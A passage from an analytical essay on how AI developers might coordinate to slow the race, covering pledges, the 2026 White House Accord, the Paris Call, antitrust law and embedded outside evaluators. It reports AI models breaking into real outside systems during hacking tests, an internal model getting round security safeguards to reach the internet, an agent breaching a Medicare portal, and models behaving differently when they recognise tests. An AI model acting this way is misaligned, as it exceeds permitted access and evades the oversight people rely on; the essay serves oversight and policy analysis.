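Liability and insurance make carelessness more expensive, but a developer that gets ahead still wins customers from its rivals. Competitors could reduce the temptation to rush by agreeing to take the same precautions or to slow down together. Such agreements are hard to keep, because each company does best if the others are careful and it isn't. Some agreements may also be illegal.

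### What makes cooperation worthwhile

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, imagine two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners. The three researchers, who worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make a company more likely to choose responsibly:

- **trust**: it expects the other company to be careful too;
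- **shared gains**: both companies do well if both are careful;
- **shared losses**: both do badly if neither is careful;
- **low exposure**: it loses little if it is careful and the other company isn't;
- **low advantage**: it gains little by cutting corners while the other company is careful.

The table gives invented payoffs for one of the companies.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
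|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company cuts corners | 8 | 4 |

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above one half. The other four conditions determine how much trust the company needs. Suppose a company that is careful alone gets 3 instead of 2, perhaps because customers reward it. It then needs only a one-in-three chance that its rival will be careful. Cutting the payoff for cheating from 8 to 6 has the same effect. So does raising the reward for joint care from 10 to 12, or lowering the payoff when both cut corners from 4 to 3.

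But if cheating on a careful rival has a payoff of 12, the company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. In a single round, no amount of trust is then enough to secure cooperation, and somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have a better chance of cooperating, because each can punish cheating later, and Askell and colleagues expect a real AI race to involve many such rounds. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they expect a narrow lead to make carelessness more tempting.

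The companies also need to be able to tell when one of them has broken the agreement. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was still competing in December 2026, and it could always decide that no rival met that description.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

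In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release and protect unreleased weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

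A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well without saying so. But its rivals couldn't tell either, so its pledge gave them little reason to trust the company.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework, define the level at which risks became intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries to score the twelve frameworks that followed. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

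Those scores measure how good the frameworks were, not whether the companies followed them. Most signatories published something, which was progress. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, yet the company faced no penalty beyond criticism.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

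The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
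2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

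The idea apparently came from one of the companies. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

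The Accord has no penalties and no timetable. It also sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it, so it did not slow the race in Gan's model. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

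Of Askell and colleagues' conditions, the Accord best meets low exposure, because a company loses little by hiring an auditor even if its rivals don't. The Accord does worst on low advantage, because a company that picks an undemanding auditor saves time and pays no fine. The audits could build trust, but only if rivals learn the results, and the Accord sends those to the company's own board.

Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which experts generally consider more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the institute has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. The AI companies have no such regulator. Trump told reporters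 that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The Accord's supporters disagree about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start. The Accord will have been useful if the companies go on to write common standards and let outsiders publish assessments against them. So far, it mostly describes what a well-run developer should already be doing.

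### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They argue in the text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. They promised mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents.

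*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta did not, and neither did the United States or China. Google and Meta did join the Accord, but Microsoft did not. A company therefore can't learn from either document which precautions all its main rivals have promised to take.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is hard to enforce. It has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and a company that skips outside testing can say that testing wasn't appropriate. The most valuable part is the shared alerts, which take little effort and let one developer fix a fault before its own models cause the same harm. They also build trust, because a company that admits its failures to competitors gives them evidence that it keeps its word.

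### Amodei's plan to slow down

Neither agreement limits speed. Amodei proposed a limit in his essay of 12 September, arguing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was getting better at building its own successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. His plan for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, has three steps:

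1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone competently, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

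Evaluators inside each company would give rivals a reason to trust one another. A joint limit on progress, if the companies could enforce it, would reduce the advantage of cheating. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

In his 30 November essay, he therefore turned to legislation and proposed five principles. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the plan.

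| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed outsiders test models, and can block both releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside each company |
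| Speed limit | A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing | A company can't train or deploy a model above set levels of ability unless its safety and security have kept up |

This proposal is much stronger than the Accord. It would change companies' incentives instead of relying on trust, because a company that cheated would be breaking the law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wants the federal rules mainly to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

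### A wait between one model and the next

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the speed limit on its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it to develop later ones. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and its staff can use the model for safety and security work in the meantime.

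A waiting period slows a fast race more than a slow one. The table shows the time between successive models, assuming that each model helps build the next and that the wait adds to the build time.

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| 60 days | 74 days | 120 days | 150 days |
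| 15 days | 29 days | 75 days | 105 days |

If building a model takes 180 days, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. If AI ever shortens that to 15 days, the same wait cuts the number of new models from about 24 a year to about 13, and a 90-day wait cuts it to between three and four. Even if building took no time, a company that waited 90 days could produce only about four new models a year. The rule is therefore a sensible way to limit runaway self-improvement, but a 14-day wait hardly slows development at its present pace.

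A company could get around the wait fairly easily. It could improve a model through many small updates, none of which counts as a significant advance, or describe work on capabilities as work on safety, which often uses the same methods. The wait would also delay the company less if it overlapped with tests the company would have run anyway. A law would need a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing one based on perplexity, which normally means how poorly a model predicts text.

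Anthropic's other delay sets it back more. It postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, falling six weeks behind lowers a developer's odds against each rival by about 10%.

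Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capability leads, from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards. Rivals may find this more convincing than the 14-day wait, since the company would struggle to reverse it quickly. But Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on them lasting.

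### How rivals responded

Nadella, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Huang, whose company sells the chips that developers use to compete, disagreed, and Parekh writes that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

Agreeing with an essay is easy, so what the companies did afterwards is better evidence. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The delay was a real sacrifice, but it followed OpenAI's own failure and doesn't show that the company would slow down because Anthropic had.

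Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This differs from Amodei's waiting period, so two companies can both support "slowing down" but want different rules. A ceiling on ability lets slower companies catch up while the leader waits, whereas a limit on the rate of progress keeps the leader ahead if everyone slows equally.

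Google DeepMind has shown less restraint. On 29 November, the day before both essays, it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's abilities. Hassabis may still favour a limit that binds everyone. Musk's reported support is likewise no evidence that xAI will delay a model if its competitors don't.

Two AI companies have recently delayed some of their own work, but no agreement currently requires either to do so again.

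### What antitrust law allows

Even if the companies wanted to sign an agreement on speed, American antitrust law might stop them. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts treat some agreements, such as plain deals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge most safety standards by whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else.

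A rough guide to the legal risk might look like this:

| What competitors do together | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about jailbreaks and security flaws | Low, if they don't share commercial plans |
| Write a common safety test | Fairly low, unless they use it to exclude a competitor |
| Agree not to release a model that fails the test | Uncertain |
| Agree to wait 60 days before using a new model in research | High |
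| Agree to limit the compute each spends on capabilities | Very high |
| Ask Congress to impose any of these limits | Low, because the law protects petitioning |

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

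Official encouragement isn't a reliable defence either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge and tacit approval would not have given the companies immunity. The Accord's signatories therefore can't assume that Trump's signature would protect them if their regular meetings moved from audits to release dates.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can share warnings and test methods under existing law, but an agreement to develop AI more slowly is much harder to defend legally.

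On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The plaintiffs will probably find an agreement hard to prove. A court normally wants evidence that competitors actually agreed, and each company can lawfully decide by itself to slow down. Executives can also lawfully argue in public for a law. But companies have to pay lawyers even in cases they win, and an executive who is being sued for praising a rival's plan has good reason to say less next time. The lawsuit may therefore make safety talks harder even if it fails.

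For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a special exemption. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense because an exemption could let the largest AI companies discuss prices, wages or customers under cover of safety. Guidance would be enough for common tests and incident reports.

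A regulator's statement that it doesn't intend to sue wouldn't be enough for a speed limit, because private plaintiffs like the subscribers could still sue. Congress could instead set the limit itself, so the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another. That is simpler than a waiver, and it would also bind companies that refuse to join an agreement.

### Would a speed limit protect the leader?

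Critics of self-policing suspect companies will write rules that suit themselves. The Accord gives them some grounds, since one signatory drafted it. Amodei's proposals raise a different suspicion, because his company, Anthropic, is leading the race he wants to slow. A general slowdown could preserve that lead and spare Anthropic the cost of defending it. In his September essay, he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

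Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. One day's share price has many causes, but it is hard to argue that investors saw the voluntary steps as a great sacrifice.

Whether the speed limit would favour Anthropic depends on how Congress drafted it. If only models that advance the frontier triggered the wait, the rule would delay the leader and help the companies behind it catch up. If every company near the frontier had to wait, their ranking would be more likely to stay the same.

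A company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong. The sensible response is to take the drafting away from the company, as a legislature can. This isn't possible with a voluntary agreement, because the companies that sign it also set its terms.

### The case for a ban

Some critics think slowing the race isn't enough, because nobody should build what developers are racing towards. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with any of the "precursor" traits it lists. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Outside Congress, a campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

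A ban has an advantage over pacing because it doesn't depend on safety research succeeding in the time gained by slowing down. If companies only slow down and the research doesn't succeed, they reach the same danger somewhat later. A ban is also simpler for an inspector to check, at least if the law defines the forbidden system clearly.

The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. The magazine Reason (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems people already use. With a narrow definition, a company might cross the line before anyone had measured it. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress.

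Amodei calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that a company with $1.5 trillion of market value at stake shouldn't be the judge of these claims.

The two sides are closest on AI self-improvement. Casar would forbid AI from building better AI, while Amodei would make a company wait between rounds of self-improvement and let evaluators block dangerous training. A legislature could start by requiring the wait and specify in the law what evidence would trigger a prohibition. The Sanders–Casar bill had not become law by early December 2026.

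### Losing to China

The most common objection to any American slowdown is that China wouldn't join it. Basu notes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Amodei shares part of the worry about China and wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips while American companies pace themselves.

He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, which leaves little room for delay. If a company builds two new models a year and waits 60 to 90 days after each, the waits take up four to six months of each year. If all progress stopped during the waits and China carried on at full speed, the lead would disappear in one to three years. It would last longer than that if researchers kept making progress with older models during the waits, as they could.

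But Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability, which is longer than American companies' entire lead over China. They can't delay that long on their own without falling behind. China would also have to slow down, either because it agreed to or because it lacked the chips to keep up. Amodei's plan therefore depends on his third step, even though he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

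Racing also achieves less than the objection implies. Chinese developers learn from published American research and can train on American models' answers, so their speed depends partly on how fast American developers move. A lead is worth much less if the leader can't control its own model. If American developers release a dangerous model first because they fear that China will, people in both countries will suffer.

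Judged by Askell and colleagues' conditions, the two countries have a lot to lose together but trust each other very little. Small agreements that either side can check are therefore the best place to start. Amodei welcomed one such step in September, when the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but a government that honestly reports an embarrassing accident gives the other side a reason to believe its next promise. An agreement on speed would need far more, including a way to tell whether a large data centre is training a frontier model or doing ordinary work.

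### How each agreement would fail

A promise with no date or number can fail without anyone noticing. The Accord's signatories never set a deadline, so competitors and governments should decide now what they would count as failure.

| Agreement | Sign that it has failed | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House pledges | A company still publishes no evidence that it protects its weights | Anyone |
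| Seoul commitments | A company releases a model above its own risk limit, or removes the limit as the model approaches it | Anyone who compares versions of its policy |
| White House Accord | A year after signing, a company can't name its outside auditor or its board committee | Anyone who asks |
| Paris Call | Signatories learn of a serious incident from the news instead of an alert | The other signatories |
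| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model works on capability research in its first two weeks, or large gains arrive through updates that never trigger the wait | Staff and evaluators inside the company |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Training starts in January although the promised security and alignment work is unfinished | Staff and evaluators inside the company |
| A legal speed limit | Capability keeps accelerating although every company reports that it has waited | A regulator with its own tests |
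| An agreement with China | Chips or electricity use at a data centre don't match what its government declared | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |

If competitors all abandon the agreement as soon as one company breaches it, a single mistake or misunderstanding can restart the race. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can prevent this. An agreement could require a company that breaks a rule to tell the others within a few days, let an outsider investigate, and stop the work in question until the investigator is satisfied. The others would keep to the agreement in the meantime, but could leave if the company refused or broke the rule again.

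## Having outsiders check that the duties are met

A law, a safety policy or an agreement between competitors restrains a developer only if somebody would notice a breach. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, so outsiders can see only what it chooses or is legally required to show them.

### What would show a breach

| Duty | What to check | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Run the promised tests | Which version the testers used, when, and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities | The company released a different version, or left a failed test out of the results |
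| Keep safeguards in force | Whether the safeguards cover every product and customer | The model answers a request that the safeguards should block |
| Report incidents | Whether the company's records match its reports | A message shows that staff knew of an incident long before the company reported it |
| Keep to an agreed pace | When training started, how much compute it used and what work the new model did | Access logs show the new model doing capability research during its waiting period |

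Anyone can check a safeguard on a public product by sending a request the safeguard should block. Outsiders mostly need the company's own records to check the other duties.

A company can also breach a duty without knowing it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed earlier. Outsiders who regularly sent test requests through every product might have found it much sooner.

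### Four forms of access

| Form of access | What outsiders see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The company's own account | Anything the company left out or never noticed |
| Testing before release | How a nearly finished model behaves in tests | Harm during training and internal use |
| Audits of process | Procedures, and records of whether staff followed them | Whether the procedures make the model safe |
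| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal use, logs and staff discussions | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's report by reading it carefully. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research, using some non-public material. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

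Outsiders can check a model directly by testing it. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models to test since GPT-4. Britain's AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who ran the test five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, so its test also exposed the public to the model. It has since changed that practice.

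A test of the finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deceptive AI, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

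A process audit, like the one the White House Accord's signatories accepted, can examine those procedures. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to having an auditor certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to having an auditor check that a company waited 14 days, because the auditor can confirm that from access logs.

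Evaluators embedded in a company can see the most, but even preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions in hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company noticed that its search had missed some. The missed transcripts revealed a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

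Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other cases as serious. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need 42 years to get through the flagged ones. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on automatic searches too, but they can test a search by planting fake incidents and counting how many it finds.

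### The comparison with bank examiners

In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison works well for access. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year because occasional visits would miss too much.

Outside evaluators have less power over AI developers than regulators have over banks. A bank must by law show examiners its records, and its regulator can order it to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its managers. An evaluator like METR can ask a developer for records and publish its concerns, but can't make the developer stop anything.

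Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably fail the independence rules for accountants.

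Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but publicity gives it some influence. If Anthropic threw out its evaluators, investors and lawmakers would want to know why. METR can publish its conclusions, whereas bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential.

Legal powers don't guarantee that outsiders will get problems fixed. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had found serious weaknesses but didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators without such powers will find it even harder to make AI developers fix problems.

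### METR's six staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Their job is to assess the risks from Anthropic's models and publish the results. Anthropic can't veto their findings (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions.

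Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

METR's first results, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested the redaction rule. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

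Anthropic's reason is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help rivals speed up theirs. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure which was right. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it, and the public can't tell whether one would have. Letting a second evaluator see the full evidence would reduce this problem without revealing anything to competitors.

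### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Scope | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports |
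| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with a study of monitoring to follow | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Its own findings |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
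| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Lessons from the work, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common procedures for matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

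In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions.

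The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying term. An unreleased prototype was the main cause of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar fault in such a prototype during this pilot, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Critics also object to the limits on assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint is unlikely to raise it under that rule.

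OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems fair, though the pilots could still find important faults, and Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

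### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much outsiders can learn from documents alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The review came out five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, but METR's staff had worked under older, weaker terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

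Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without its knowledge, and that it would probably prevent most kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It also included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not an independent opinion.

METR thought the risk was probably low because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

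The last criticism is the most serious. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. The company's method gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" result should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 83%. If the method gave a "low" result just 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same result should raise it to about 97%.

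The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell the public this without revealing the examples, which is a good reason to let outsiders read the full text.

As in May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic is unlikely to have written this review. A sceptic could still suspect METR of going easy on a company it works with, and a right of veto may affect what reviewers write even if nobody uses it.

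### Evaluators who depend on the company

In all these arrangements, the developer chose its own evaluators. A company can pick a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Refusing payment only partly solves the problem. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and approves the staff who take part.

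Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Refusing the offer suggests some independence, and Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its findings will be weaker evidence for outsiders than those of a group with no commercial ties to OpenAI.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. A legislature could require this and bar evaluators from taking a job at that company for a year or two afterwards. It could also have a regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all frontier developers, so that evaluators wouldn't lose future work by writing a harsh report.

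### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects how they behave. In its August risk report, Anthropic says one limit of its argument is that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

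A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test may also do real damage. In the four cases in which Claude got into real systems, the testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was online because of a setup error.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much if the model recognises them all as tests. Evaluators can instead examine records of the model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test, and compare versions from different stages of training. They can also study a model's internal workings, as Goodfire plans to. None of these methods is reliable enough yet to replace the others, and all require more access than a pre-release test provides.

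### Incidents reported late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't hear about it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called it unacceptable that the incident took two months to detect and report. The direct harm was small in both cases, but until they were told, the people responsible for the portal and the website couldn't look for other damage or prevent a repeat.

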